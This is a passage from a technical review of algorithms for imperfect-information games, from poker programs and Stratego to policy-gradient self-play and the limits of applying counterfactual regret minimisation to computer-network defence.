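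A chess program handles a large game by looking a few moves ahead and estimating the value of each position it reaches. This fails when information is hidden, as Brown and Sandholm show with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which one player moves first in secret. If the first player's program evaluates each move against an opponent who plays the equilibrium mixture, all three moves are worth zero, so always choosing rock looks as good as any other strategy. But an opponent who notices will switch to paper, so rock, like a bluff, has no fixed value.

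DeepStack looks ahead in a way that allows for this. Between decisions it remembers two lists. One holds the probability that it would have played this way with each of its possible hands, and the other holds a limit on what the opponent should be able to earn with each of theirs. When it has to act, DeepStack proceeds as follows:

1. It builds a small game that starts from the current cards and bets and, early in a hand, ends a few actions later.
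2. It solves that game with CFR, keeping the opponent within the limits in the second list.
3. Where the small game stops before the end of the hand, a neural network estimates what each possible hand is worth to each player. The team trained this network on millions of random poker situations that it had already solved.
4. It acts according to the solution, updates both lists and discards the rest.

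This takes less than five seconds. Moravčík and colleagues prove that DeepStack's exploitability is less than k₁ε + k₂/√T, where ε is now the network's error, T is the number of CFR passes, and k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. But the guarantee applies only if the program considers every possible bet. In its matches, DeepStack considered only two or three bet sizes plus betting everything, so the proof did not cover the version that played. The method for finding weaknesses won nothing from DeepStack, although a better method might have won something.

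Libratus, which Brown and Sandholm (2017) developed independently at Carnegie Mellon University, computes a *blueprint* strategy for an abstraction of the whole game before play starts. It follows the blueprint in the early betting rounds, then solves a more detailed model of the rest of the hand, called a subgame. To keep the new strategy safe, the subgame gives the opponent a choice, for each set of private cards they might hold, between playing on and taking the payoff that the blueprint predicts. This choice exposes any new strategy that would give the opponent more than the blueprint did. Libratus also records the bets its opponents make and computes better responses to bet sizes missing from the blueprint.

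Pluribus uses a similar approach for six players. When it looks ahead, it assumes that each player will finish the hand with one of four strategies: the blueprint, or a version of it that folds more often, calls more often or raises more often. Having to do well against all four discourages one-sided play.

### How the programs did against professionals

The table shows the main matches, all at no-limit hold'em.

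| Program | Players per game | Human opponents | Hands | Average win (mbb per hand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepStack** (2016) | 2 | 33 professionals | 44,852 | 492 |
| **Libratus** (2017) | 2 | 4 leading specialists | 120,000 | 147 |
| **Pluribus** (2019) | 6 | 13 professionals, five at a time | 10,000 | 48 |

We can't rank the programs by these margins, because the opponents and games were different. DeepStack's opponents were professionals recruited through a poker federation, and only 11 of the 33 finished the requested 3,000 hands. DeepStack won by an average of 394 mbb against those 11, and beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin. Libratus faced specialists in the two-player game competing for shares of $200,000. It finished $1,766,250 in chips ahead, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*.

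The Pluribus result is less certain statistically. Its standard error was 25 mbb, even after a correction for luck, so the margin was just under two standard errors above zero. A separate test supports the result. Carnegie Mellon University says two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, and Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold’em* gives the program's margin as 32 mbb.

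With six players, CFR is not guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium. Each player's average regret still approaches zero, but the argument that low regret leads to equilibrium holds only when there are two players and one's loss is exactly the other's gain.

Even an equilibrium strategy would protect a player less in six-player poker than in two-player poker. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a game in which each player chooses a place on a ring and wants to be as far from the others as possible. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player chooses a place from a different equilibrium, they may end up close together. The evidence that Pluribus plays well therefore comes from its results in actual games.

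Computing Pluribus's blueprint took 12,400 core hours, while Cepheus needed nearly 8 million. Renting that computing time for Pluribus would have cost about $144. A coarse blueprint was enough because Pluribus could refine its strategy during play.

### Replacing the table with a neural network

Ordinary CFR stores a number for every action at every information set, and someone has to design the abstraction that keeps this table to a manageable size. Brown, Lerer and colleagues replace the table with neural networks in *Deep CFR*, which repeats the following steps:

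1. It plays through part of the game many times with external sampling and records the regret for each action it tries.
2. It adds these records to a large memory.
3. It trains a new network from scratch to predict an action's average regret from the cards and the betting.
4. It applies regret matching to the network's predictions to get the next strategy.

At the end, another network learns the average strategy. A network can apply what it has learned about one hand to similar hands, so it does not need a separate entry for each one. The researchers tested Deep CFR on a shortened form of hold'em with more than a billion information sets, using a network with fewer than 100,000 adjustable numbers.

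Deep CFR did better than neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) and was competitive with programs built on hand-designed poker abstractions. Its guarantee is weaker than that of ordinary CFR because average regret falls only to a level that depends on the network's prediction error, so more passes cannot make up for an inaccurate network.

On average, each sampled regret equals the *advantage* of an action, meaning how much more it earns than the current policy. Many policy gradient methods in RL adjust the policy using estimates of the same quantity. Deep CFR differs mainly in that it accumulates these estimates over all past strategies and plays the average of those strategies.

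### Programs that combine both approaches

Two later systems, ReBeL and Student of Games, combine RL with regret-based search. ReBeL learns from self-play to estimate how much a situation is worth given both players' beliefs, and uses those estimates to look ahead. Student of Games plays chess and Go as well as games with hidden information, and Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues (2021) describe ReBeL as the system most closely related to it.

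At each decision, Student of Games starts with a small tree of possible continuations. It alternates between updating regrets on that tree and adding promising new branches, while a neural network estimates the value of situations beyond the tree. The searches and the results of self-play games then become training data for the network, which makes later searches more accurate. AlphaZero, the RL program that mastered chess and Go, improves through a similar loop, but its search method is unreliable when information is hidden.

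In two-player no-limit hold'em, Student of Games beat Slumbot, the best openly available program, by 7 mbb per hand, with a margin of error of 3. In Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives hunt a fugitive they rarely see, it won 55% of games against the leading program, even when that program searched far more of the game. At Go, it was much weaker than AlphaZero and won 2 of 400 games in one test. Schmid and colleagues suspect that regret-based search is less efficient in games with no hidden information.

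Student of Games also has to list every private situation that each player could be in, given what both can see. This is easy with 1,326 poker hands, but can take far too much computation in games where more is hidden.

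## Is reinforcement learning still weaker in games of hidden information?

Until recently, most researchers assumed that plain reinforcement learning was unsuited to games with hidden information. Samuel Sokota of Carnegie Mellon University recalls in MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* (2026) that people had "pretty much taken for granted" the need for specialised game-theoretic algorithms. They had good reasons, since simple self-play tends to cycle between strategies and programs based on counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) had beaten professionals at poker.

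Newer evidence contradicts much of this view. Carefully tuned policy gradient methods have matched or beaten the specialised methods that also learn with neural networks. They have also produced programs that beat the best human players of two large games. CFR remains the safer choice when a computer can work through the whole game tree, and some of the strongest programs still use it.

### Why the older evidence was weak

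PPO was often a losing baseline in earlier studies. Rudolph and colleagues suggest that poor settings may explain this. Most researchers did not expect PPO to work, so they had little reason to tune it. They may also have borrowed settings from single-player problems, where an agent usually needs less encouragement to act randomly.

The tests were also hard to interpret. When strategies can beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, winning a match does not show which player is less exploitable. Researchers measured exploitability directly, but mostly in tiny games such as Leduc hold'em. A learner in a tiny game meets the same few situations repeatedly and succeeds by getting the probabilities of its actions exactly right, whereas in a large game it must play sensibly in situations it has never seen.

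### How regularisation damps the cycling

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, showed how a policy gradient method can avoid cycling. Their algorithm, magnetic mirror descent (MMD), chooses each new policy π to maximise:

average value of π's actions − α × KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) × KL(π, current policy)

KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The policy ρ is the "magnet", and it usually chooses every action equally often. α sets how strongly ρ pulls the policy being trained towards it, and the step size η limits how far the trained policy can move in one update.

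For a single decision, the solution is a short formula, where q(a) is the estimated value of action a:

new π(a) ∝ [current π(a) × ρ(a)^(αη) × e^(ηq(a))]^(1/(1+αη))

Suppose two actions are equally good and the current policy chooses one of them 90% of the time. Without the magnet, that probability would stay at 90%. With α = 1, η = 0.1 and a magnet that weights both actions equally, it falls to 88% after one update. The policy therefore drifts back toward randomness unless an action keeps earning more than the alternatives.

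Small steps matter because the opponent is changing too, and a player who takes a large step may be responding to a strategy the opponent is about to abandon. Sokota and colleagues prove that the policies converge if the step size η is at most α/L², where L measures how strongly one player's strategy affects the other's payoffs. Without the magnet, α is zero, so the guarantee no longer applies, and the simplest version of the method cycles or diverges at any step size.

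The magnet also shifts the point where the players settle, called a quantal response equilibrium. The earlier two-server game shows how far it moves. The largest payoff in that game is 3, so L = 3. The last column shows how many updates are guaranteed to halve the distance to this equilibrium, using the largest permitted step.

| Strength of the magnet (α) | Defender watches the database | Attacker targets the database | Updates to halve the distance |
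|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 73.9% | 51.1% | 7 |
| **0.1** | 77.4% | 28.1% | about 620 |
| **0.01** | 75.3% | 25.3% | about 62,000 |
| **Nash equilibrium** | 75% | 25% | – |

With a strong magnet, the players settle quickly, but away from the Nash equilibrium. A defender who knew that the attacker targeted the database half the time would always watch it, cutting the attacker's average gain from 0.75 to 0.49. With a weak magnet, the players settle close to the equilibrium, but the guaranteed rate of progress is very slow. A sensible schedule therefore starts with a strong magnet and large steps, then reduces both.

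In four small games, MMD performed competitively with CFR, which no standard RL algorithm had done. PPO has similar features, including a bonus for randomness and a limit on the size of each update, so Rudolph and colleagues predicted that a well-tuned PPO would also do well.

### The largest comparison so far

To test this prediction, they wrote software that calculates exact exploitability in five games with between 6 and 27 million information sets. Four are versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex (a game about connecting opposite sides of a board) in which players cannot see each other's moves. The fifth is Liar's Dice, a bluffing game. The software calculates the worst-case opponent's result directly, so the measurement does not depend on how well anyone trains an opponent.

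They compared seven algorithms. For each algorithm in each game, they tried 50 combinations of settings three times each, which took 5,250 runs. They then ran the best five from each set ten more times each, adding 1,750 runs. These extra runs guard against choosing settings that did well the first time only by luck.

| Approach | Algorithms | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Generic policy gradient** | PPO, PPG (a relative of PPO), MMD | Lowest exploitability overall, with little between them |
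| **Policy gradient with a moving magnet** | R-NaD | Sometimes close, usually worse |
| **Fictitious play** | NFSP | Sometimes close, usually worse |
| **Double oracle** | PSRO | Mostly poor, but sometimes found an equilibrium in one game |
| **CFR with neural networks** | ESCHER | Uncompetitive in all five games |

The generic policy gradient methods also matched or beat the others in head-to-head play. This is strong evidence that such methods can succeed when information is hidden.

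The study by Rudolph and colleagues is weaker evidence for a general ranking of the algorithms. They note that four of the five games are similar, and that they tested only the original versions of NFSP and PSRO and one CFR-based method. Each run lasted 10 million steps, and early trials suggested that all the algorithms would have kept improving with more training. The policy gradient methods may also have had an advantage, because their initial setting for randomness came from the MMD research, which had already used two of the five games.

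Rudolph and colleagues used CFR on an explicit game tree to compute a near-equilibrium player as a reference for the direct matches. It was not one of the seven competitors, so it did not lose this comparison. ESCHER is a different method that estimates regrets with neural networks from sampled games.

That estimation is difficult. One approach gives extra weight to sampled games that were unlikely to occur, but in long games these weights vary so much that it is hard to train a network on them. ESCHER avoids the weights by choosing its own actions evenly at random when it collects data, so the data includes too little of the play that matters.

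### Stratego

The board game Stratego tests the same idea with far more hidden information. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag, and a piece's identity stays hidden until it attacks or is attacked. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible private hands in Texas hold'em. Gabriele Farina, who worked on the leading Stratego program, says in Zewe (2026), *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*, that techniques developed for poker "definitely could not scale" to Stratego.

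DeepNash, an earlier Stratego program, used R-NaD. This method finds a solution with one reference policy and then makes that solution the new reference, which lets the policy approach a Nash equilibrium (Physics Today, *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego*). Google DeepMind (2022) reported that DeepNash ranked in the all-time top three on the largest online Stratego platform, but it did not surpass the best players.

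*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1 in a 20-game series against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player of all time. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the 2025 world championship.

Ataraxos learned by self-play. Its training began with large updates and a strong pull toward randomness, then reduced both. Weakening the pull too slowly left the program underdeveloped, while weakening it too quickly made it improve fast at first but then become predictable and often easy to exploit.

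Policy gradient learning was only part of the system. Before each move, Ataraxos also searches:

1. A separate network, trained on self-play games, generates likely identities for the opponent's hidden pieces.
2. For each candidate move, the program plays ahead up to 40 moves, using its own policy for both sides, and estimates who is winning.
3. It treats the results as new training data, makes one MMD update for the current decision only, and draws its move from the updated policy.

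This takes about 1.3 seconds and doesn't require listing every possible arrangement. The network learns to estimate arrangements from Ataraxos's own style of play, so its estimates may be less accurate against an opponent who arranges pieces very differently. It was trained in a way meant to reduce this problem.

The main training run took a week on 16 GPUs, and training the whole system cost a few thousand dollars. Its self-play training used about 1/500th as much computation as DeepNash's and 1/30th as many games.

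Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos would not adapt, and had three weeks to look for weaknesses in its strategy. This makes the result more convincing than one from a short match. But a program trained to beat Ataraxos might still find weaknesses that Niemeijer missed.

The same approach produced the first program to outperform top players at Barrage, a shorter version of Stratego. It also set new records for AI in the cooperative game Hanabi and in dou dizhu, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third.

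### A real-time game

Self-play can also work without any search. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a PPO agent trained for an online strategy game in which both players move every half-second. Each player builds an army on a grid and tries to capture the opponent's base, but sees only the cells next to its own territory and a scoreboard showing the total size of each army.

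The agent beat the two highest-rated human players 189–67 and 32–18. The 32–18 result is less certain, because the 95% lower bound on the win rate is 51%. Over two months on the public ladder, the agent won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games and finished first in all ten weekly rankings.

The agent trained only against the current version of itself, whereas many earlier programs for large games kept a pool of past opponents. Its reward depended only on whether it won or lost. Training took seven days on four GPUs, and the finished agent ran on a laptop without a GPU.

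It did need help to get started, because the bases are at least 17 steps apart and two untrained agents acting at random almost never finish a game. Straka and colleagues began with bases a few steps apart and gradually moved them further away. The penetration-testing agents in NASimJax had a similar problem and learned more from networks with short attacks.

For the deployed agent, the researchers also averaged the neural network's parameters over roughly the last thousand training rounds. From early in training onward, the averaged network was about 65 rating points stronger than the latest network, enough to win about 59% of games between them. The researchers suggest that the averaged network retains responses to older strategies that the latest network has started to lose. CFR and fictitious play average strategies for a related reason, but averaging a network's parameters has no comparable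 guarantee.

The agent also seems to have learned something like an estimate of where the hidden base is. Straka and colleagues divided the map into 64 patches and examined which patch one part of the network focused on. After the armies had met but before either base was visible, that patch contained the opponent's base 32% of the time, compared with 1.6% for a random guess. This does not prove that the agent uses the information to choose its moves.

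### Obscuro and the case for search

Obscuro has also extended regret minimisation to Fog of War chess, in which players see only the squares their pieces can move to. In *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2026) report that it beat the top-ranked human 16–4. It also won 97 of 100 games against players of varying strength.

Obscuro relies on search during the game, and regret minimisation is at the centre of it. For each move, it proceeds as follows:

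1. It updates a list of every position that fits what it has seen, usually up to a million, and picks a few hundred at random.
2. It builds a small game from these positions and its earlier calculations.
3. It repeatedly improves both players' strategies with a fast version of CFR while adding promising moves to the game tree.
4. When time runs out, it chooses among at most three of the most probable moves.

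The hard part is deciding which positions to leave out. Earlier poker programs had to account for what each player might believe about the other's beliefs, and so on without end. This involves at most about 1.6 million card combinations in two-player hold'em, but can involve 10¹⁸ positions in Fog of War chess. Obscuro drops a position if its information implies that the opponent knows Obscuro has ruled that position out. This shortcut can be wrong in theory, but it worked well in practice.

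Obscuro evaluated positions with Stockfish, a very strong program for ordinary chess, and few other problems offer such a tool. When Zhang and Sandholm replaced Stockfish's evaluation with a simple count of pieces and visible squares, the original version scored 82% against the weaker one. The weaker version still narrowly beat the previous best program, so the search was valuable too. Zhang and Sandholm did not test Obscuro against a policy gradient agent, so these matches do not show which approach would play Fog of War chess better.

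### Noise in the learning signal

PPO usually estimates an action's advantage over the current policy with *generalised advantage estimation* (GAE), which adds up the differences between expected and actual results over later steps. Fan and Farina (2026) found in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* that these estimates are unnecessarily noisy when good play is random.

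The paper's example is a coin-matching game. The first player secretly chooses heads or tails, then wins 1 if the second player's choice matches and loses 1 if it does not. At equilibrium, the second player chooses evenly at random, so the first player's advantage from choosing heads is zero. But if GAE counts the later step fully, it estimates that advantage as +1 after a match and −1 otherwise, so every individual estimate is wrong even though the estimates average to zero.

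In a single-player problem, this noise mostly fades as the agent settles on its best actions. In a game with hidden information it can persist, because the players have to keep randomising. Fan and Farina remove it by estimating the value of each later action and subtracting the part of the result that came from the random choice. In the coin game, the corrected result is zero every time if the estimates are accurate.

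With this change, which added only about 5% to the computation, PPO's exploitability was more than 15% lower than that of well-tuned alternatives in three of the large games that Rudolph and colleagues used. In two-player no-limit hold'em, the agent, which did not search during play, beat the program Slumbot by 33 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a margin of error of 19, though Fan and Farina do not call the result decisive.

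Their finding is a valid criticism of standard PPO, but it does not support a return to CFR, because the alternatives in the exploitability tests were all policy gradient methods and the remedy is a better policy gradient method. For that method, the training program must have access to both sides' hidden information and be able to list the available actions, and there is no general proof that the method converges.

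### Learning during play

Ataraxos makes only one policy update before each move. Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, let an agent train for longer on its current situation. This is risky because the agent may train on a wrong belief about what the opponent did earlier and become easier to exploit.

One safeguard is to give the imagined opponent the same kind of choice as in Libratus, between playing on and taking a fixed payoff. The other safeguard is to keep the magnet fixed at the original strategy. If that strategy has exploitability ε, solving the whole game again with a fixed magnet of strength η gives an exploitability of at most:

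ε + R × √(4ε/η)

Here R measures the size of the payoffs. The guarantee rules out a complete collapse but still allows substantial harm. With ε = 0.01 and both R and η equal to 1, the limit is 0.21, 21 times the original exploitability.

In practice, the extra training helped weak strategies most. In the game Battleship, agents that used it won more than 80% of games against agents that did not, whereas Ataraxos's one-update method gave only a small gain. But in two small card games, one version of the extra training made the best strategies slightly more exploitable. The researchers attribute this increase partly to noise and too little computing time.

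A learned model can also support search. *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model* (2025) reports win rates of up to 80% against R-NaD once look-ahead was added, in games where some decisions involve more than 10¹⁸ possible states. Policy gradient learning and search therefore work well together.

### What decides the choice

If the rules and probabilities are known and the game tree is small enough, CFR is hard to outperform. A policy gradient method may reach a similar strategy, but it needs more tuning and has a weaker guarantee.

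As hidden information grows, listing every possibility becomes impractical. Obscuro shows that regret-based search can still work when a computer can store every position consistent with one player's observations. In Stratego, even that list would be far too long, so sampling from a learned belief is more practical.

The third condition is a fast and accurate simulator. Ataraxos learned from 208 billion game steps, and the Generals.io simulator can run more than 40 million steps per second. FOE-Dreamer's defender learned from an emulated network that took one step every five seconds. At that speed, eight copies of the network would need about 4,100 years to produce 208 billion steps. NASimJax could produce them in about 14 hours, but it has no defender and leaves out much of what happens on a real network.

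*NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) addresses this problem and names automated cyber defence as one possible use. The system learns a model of the game from a limited number of real interactions, then trains both players inside that model. In five benchmark games, it needed fewer real interactions to learn than the same methods without a model, especially early in training. The learned model can still fail in games with a lot of chance, a problem the paper leaves open.

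They also argue that the model's training data must include both players' actions. With that data, nine observations are enough to learn every payoff in rock-paper-scissors, one for each pair of moves. If the data include only the learner's own moves, rock sometimes wins and sometimes loses, and the effect of the rules can't be separated from the effect of the opponent's habits. Like FOE-Dreamer, such a system therefore needs a test network where researchers can record the attacker's actions.

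## Can regret minimisation be applied to network security?

Researchers have applied counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) to several security problems, mostly small planning problems such as where to send a patrol. No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to use it to defend a computer network. Recent network games use other methods, such as the one in the Dartmouth team's *Nash Q-Network for Multi-Agent Cybersecurity Simulation* (2025) and Flip-PSRO, the version of double oracle that Cadet and colleagues use. One likely reason is that networks don't meet most of the conditions that make CFR work well in poker.

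### Patrols and ticket inspectors

CFR had already transformed computer poker, but Lisý, Davis and Bowling (2016) observed in *Counterfactual Regret Minimization in Sequential Security Games* that nobody had applied the results to real-world security. They mention network administrators as possible users, but tested CFR+ on two physical problems. In the first, an evader tries to cross a grid without meeting a patroller, who must return to base before the game ends. In the second, an inspector works a three-hour shift on a train line while passengers decide whether to buy a $1.50 ticket. The inspector earns $100 for each passenger caught without one.

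The table shows the largest version of each game and how long each method took to get within 0.01 of equilibrium. In the ticket game, an error of that size is worth about $3 across 30,000 passengers.

| Game | States for each player | CFR+ | Fastest alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Crossing a 12 × 24 grid** | 5,041 and 6,118 | 119 minutes | Double oracle, almost 10 hours |
| **Inspecting 30 stations** | 4,699 and 15,362 | 74 minutes | Linear programming, 226 minutes |

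At ten times the precision, CFR+ lost this advantage, and double oracle was faster even on the smallest grid. The researchers reasonably consider the extra precision irrelevant because the models only approximate the real problems.

A more serious limitation for network defence is that neither player learns anything about the other's moves until the game is over. Each side therefore needs a plan only for its own few thousand states. A defender who responds to alerts doesn't fit this model, because an alert gives information about what the attacker has done. Hammar classes the work as resource allocation rather than intrusion response.

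Papers on "network security games" may not be about computers. In *Solving Large-Scale Extensive-Form Network Security Games via Neural Fictitious Self-Play* (2021), the defender tracks a moving attacker by GPS and tries to catch them before they reach a target. The defender always knows where the attacker is, which is usually not the case on a computer network.

### Work closer to computer networks

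*Counterfactual regret minimization for integrated cyber and air defense resource allocation* (Keith and Ahner, 2021) models an attacker and a defender who compete in both physical and cyber space. Keith and Ahner solved the game exactly with linear programming and used counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) for large versions. CFR cut computing time by 95% and stayed within 3% of the optimum. Discounted CFR took 36% less time than CFR.

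Keith and Ahner also studied how to exploit a predictable opponent without becoming too exploitable. They tried a version of CFR that limits which strategies the defender may use, but a form of linear programming did better, gaining 10.8 units for each unit of added risk. *Solving Large Extensive-Form Games with Strategy Constraints* (2018) had already proved that CFR can find the best strategy within such limits, and used them to reduce risk in security games. A network's owner might use such a limit to cap how often a defender shuts down an important server.

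The closest of these applications to a real intrusion concerns a honeypot, a decoy system meant to keep an attacker busy. *Optimization mechanism of attack and defense strategy in honeypot game* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) models the whole encounter between one honeypot and one attacker, who gradually forms a belief about whether the system is real. This is a much smaller game than one covering a whole network. An algorithm based on Deep CFR finds an approximate equilibrium, in which the attacker leaves once its belief that the system is fake reaches a threshold, and the honeypot picks responses that delay that moment. The stopping game also has thresholds, but there the defender is the uncertain player.

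Cotae and Reindorf (2021), in *Using Counterfactual Regret Minimization and Monte Carlo Tree Search for Cybersecurity Threats*, combine CFR with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a game tree by random sampling. They aim to detect patterns in a hacker's behaviour. This is an unusual use of CFR, which computes strategies rather than classifying data. Their summary gives no game size, comparison or detection rate, so it doesn't show whether the combination works.

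*Counterfactual Regret Minimization for Anti-Jamming Game of Frequency Agile Radar* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2022) offers more detailed evidence about Deep CFR. In its game, a radar sends four pulses and chooses among 27 frequency patterns for each. The jammer has five options per pulse. It can block one of three frequencies, spread its signal across all three, or copy the first frequency it detects. The game can unfold in about 332 million ways.

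When both sides learned, Deep CFR's exploitability fell faster than that of neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) or DQN (Q-learning with a neural network). DQN did not always converge. The researchers then trained each method against four opponents that followed fixed rules. The table gives the probability that the radar detects its target, which the radar tries to raise and the jammer tries to lower.

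| Learner and fixed opponent | Deep CFR | DQN | NFSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Jammer against a radar that keeps one frequency per pulse** | 78.3% | 86.7% | 87.1% |
| **Jammer against a radar that never repeats a frequency within a pulse** | 88.5% | 67.9% | 90.7% |
| **Radar against a jammer limited to two frequencies** | 93.8% | 95.6% | 93.4% |
| **Radar against a jammer that always copies** | 96.1% | 88.7% | 96.1% |

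DQN did best in two of the four cases. This isn't surprising, since a fixed opponent turns the game into a single-agent problem, which DQN was designed for. The radar game also suits CFR unusually well. It always ends after four pulses, and each side learns the other's choice after every pulse, whereas a network's defender is not told what the attacker just did.

Networks also offer far more actions than a radar. A team of eight agents with ten actions each has 10⁸ joint actions, and ordinary CFR needs a regret for each at every information set. *CFR-MIX* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) instead gives each agent its own strategy, which takes only 80 probabilities. A neural network learns regrets for the individual actions, and the product of these is the regret for the joint action. The researchers report that this did significantly better than existing algorithms in several games.

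The team loses some coordination in exchange for this saving. Suppose two guards want to toss one coin to decide whether both watch the north gate or both watch the south. If each tosses a separate coin, they end up at different gates half the time. CFR-MIX can represent only separate tosses, so the team may do worse than at the true equilibrium. The method also assumes that all members of the team see the same things, which the five defenders in CAGE 4 do not.

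### Writing a network down as a game tree

To calculate regrets, CFR needs the available actions, the payoffs and the probability of every chance event. In a network, the chance events include false alerts and user behaviour, and defenders can only estimate how likely these are. An attacker may also know of a vulnerability unknown to the defender, and CFR can't calculate the regret for an action missing from the game tree. Sampling versions of CFR can use a simulator in place of written rules, but the simulator's accuracy then limits how good their strategies can be.

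Even when the rules are fully known, the game tree quickly becomes too large. Suppose the defender sees one of 10 alert levels at each step and then chooses between 2 actions. Each step multiplies the number of histories by 20, so 20 steps give 20²⁰, or about 10²⁶, which is about a hundred million times the number of situations in two-player limit hold'em. In Hammar and Stadler's test network, where each step lasts 30 seconds, 20 steps take only ten minutes.

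Grouping the alerts into two levels would cut the number to about 10¹², but the defender could no longer tell a slightly high count from an extreme one. The threshold strategies in the stopping game avoid the problem by compressing the history into a belief, which requires a model of how the alerts arise.

CFR also needs the game to end, but a network runs for years and an attacker can wait. Researchers can split the problem into episodes, like the 500-step episodes of CAGE 4, or discount later rewards until they hardly matter. With γ = 0.9, a planner can stop after about 50 steps, but there are already about 10⁶⁵ histories by then. At 30 seconds per step, the defender would also give very little weight to anything more than 25 minutes away, so it would handle an intrusion that lasts for days poorly.

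### What happens when the defender forgets

CFR's guarantee requires perfect recall. A defender could in principle have it, because a computer can log every alert. But no table can hold an entry for each of 10²⁶ histories, so designers often limit what the defender remembers. In *Regularization for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2023), an attacker spreads through an attack graph, a map of how one foothold leads to others. To keep the game manageable, the defender remembers only a fixed number of past observations.

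*No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lanctot, Gibson and colleagues, 2012) shows that when CFR is applied to games with imperfect recall, the average regret at each information set still approaches zero. But those regrets no longer limit the regret for the whole game, so the strategy may stay far from equilibrium.

Some forgetting is harmless. In a poker game with dice, each player rolls one die in each of two rounds, and the higher total wins. A player who remembers only the total loses nothing, because a 1 followed by a 5 is worth exactly as much as a 4 followed by a 2. This cuts CFR's memory use by 67%. Lanctot and colleagues prove that CFR keeps its guarantee if the situations that a player merges by forgetting match in four ways:

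1. Their payoffs are the same, or differ only by a constant factor.
2. So are the probabilities of the chance events.
3. The opponent cannot tell the situations apart.
4. The player has the same choices, and learns the same things, from then on.

If the payoffs match only roughly, regret falls to a level that depends on the mismatch. Breaking the third condition can be much worse. The researchers built a small game in which CFR gets stuck from the third pass onward, and one player permanently gives up a better option. That option helps only if the player also makes the right choice later, but at that later decision the player has merged two situations that call for opposite choices. Their regrets cancel out, so CFR learns nothing.

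A defender who keeps only recent alerts will usually break this third condition. If the attacker sees everything, as in Hammar's one-sided models, it can distinguish any two alert histories that the defender has merged, so the theorem gives no guarantee for the defender.

CFR may still work reasonably well. In the dice game Bluff, players who remembered only the last eight bids needed 85% less memory, and their regret was very slightly higher after millions of passes. Regret rose as the players remembered fewer bids. This suggests that remembering only a long enough window of recent alerts might do little harm. But Lanctot and colleagues could check the effect on regret because the full version of Bluff has only about 10¹⁰ histories, and nobody could run the same check on a network with 10²⁶ histories.

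The patrol and ticket games also involve forgetting, since a player's strategy depends on where it is and not on how it got there. Lisý and colleagues first argued that these games meet an extended version of the four conditions. They later found a mistake in that proof and published a different one. In the new proof, payoffs from earlier moves cancel out of the regret because they are the same whatever the player does next. CFR+ is therefore still guaranteed to converge in these games. The proof requires that neither player observes the other, so it doesn't apply to a defender who watches alerts.

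### More than two players, and mixed motives

A company may face several attackers who are unaware of each other. A designer can treat them as one player, which is safe but pessimistic because it assumes perfect coordination. Combining several defenders into one player is harder, because the combined player lacks perfect recall (as in Hanabi) unless the defenders share all their information.

The requirement of exactly opposed interests is easier to work around. The designer can set the attacker's gain equal to the defender's loss, whatever the attacker really wants. An equilibrium strategy for that game still guarantees the defender a minimum payoff, because an attacker with other goals can do no more damage than one trying only to maximise it. The patrol game already makes a similar approximation by counting the evader's travel costs as gains for the patroller.

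The drawback is that the defender prepares for attacks nobody has a reason to make. A thief who wants to stay hidden gains nothing by crashing every server. *CyGym* gives the attacker and defender separate goals to account for this, but then low regret on both sides no longer implies a Nash equilibrium.

### Searching over beliefs instead of histories

When the defender is the only player who lacks information, a planner can avoid listing histories. *Dynamic Programming for One-Sided Partially Observable Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2016) gave the first algorithm for a class of pursuit games with no time limit in which the evader always knows where the pursuers are. The pursuers' strategy depends only on their own positions and their belief about the evader, so the table doesn't grow with the length of the game, and the game doesn't need to end.

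*Heuristic search value iteration* (HSVI) speeds up this approach by keeping a lower and an upper bound on the value of each belief. For example, suppose one defensive plan guarantees a reward of 0 if a host is clean and −10 if it is compromised, while another guarantees −1 and −3. If the defender believes there is a 50% chance that the host is compromised, the plans guarantee average rewards of −5 and −2, so the value is at least −2. Suppose the value is also known to be at most 0 when the host is certainly clean and at most −3 when it is certainly compromised. Uncertainty can't help the defender, so at 50% the value is at most the average of these two bounds, −1.5.

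The true value therefore lies between −2 and −1.5. HSVI plays forward from the starting belief towards beliefs where the gap between the bounds is wide, narrows the gap there, and repeats until the gap at the starting belief is small enough. Unlike a defender trained with PPO, the resulting defender has a proven limit on how far its strategy can be from the best possible one.

*Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* applies this kind of search to lateral movement. The attacker picks a path from the machines it has infected to a target, and the defender places a honeypot on one of the connections. The defender then learns only whether it detected the attacker. The state is the set of infected machines, so a network of 20 machines can have about a million states.

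*Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025) lists what the definition of such a game must contain: finite sets of states, actions and observations, the starting probabilities, and functions for how the state changes, what the defender sees and what each outcome is worth. A real network comes with none of these functions. Hammar and Stadler needed eight days of alerts to estimate just two distributions. A model that distinguishes a million states would need far more data, or strong assumptions about how machines resemble each other.

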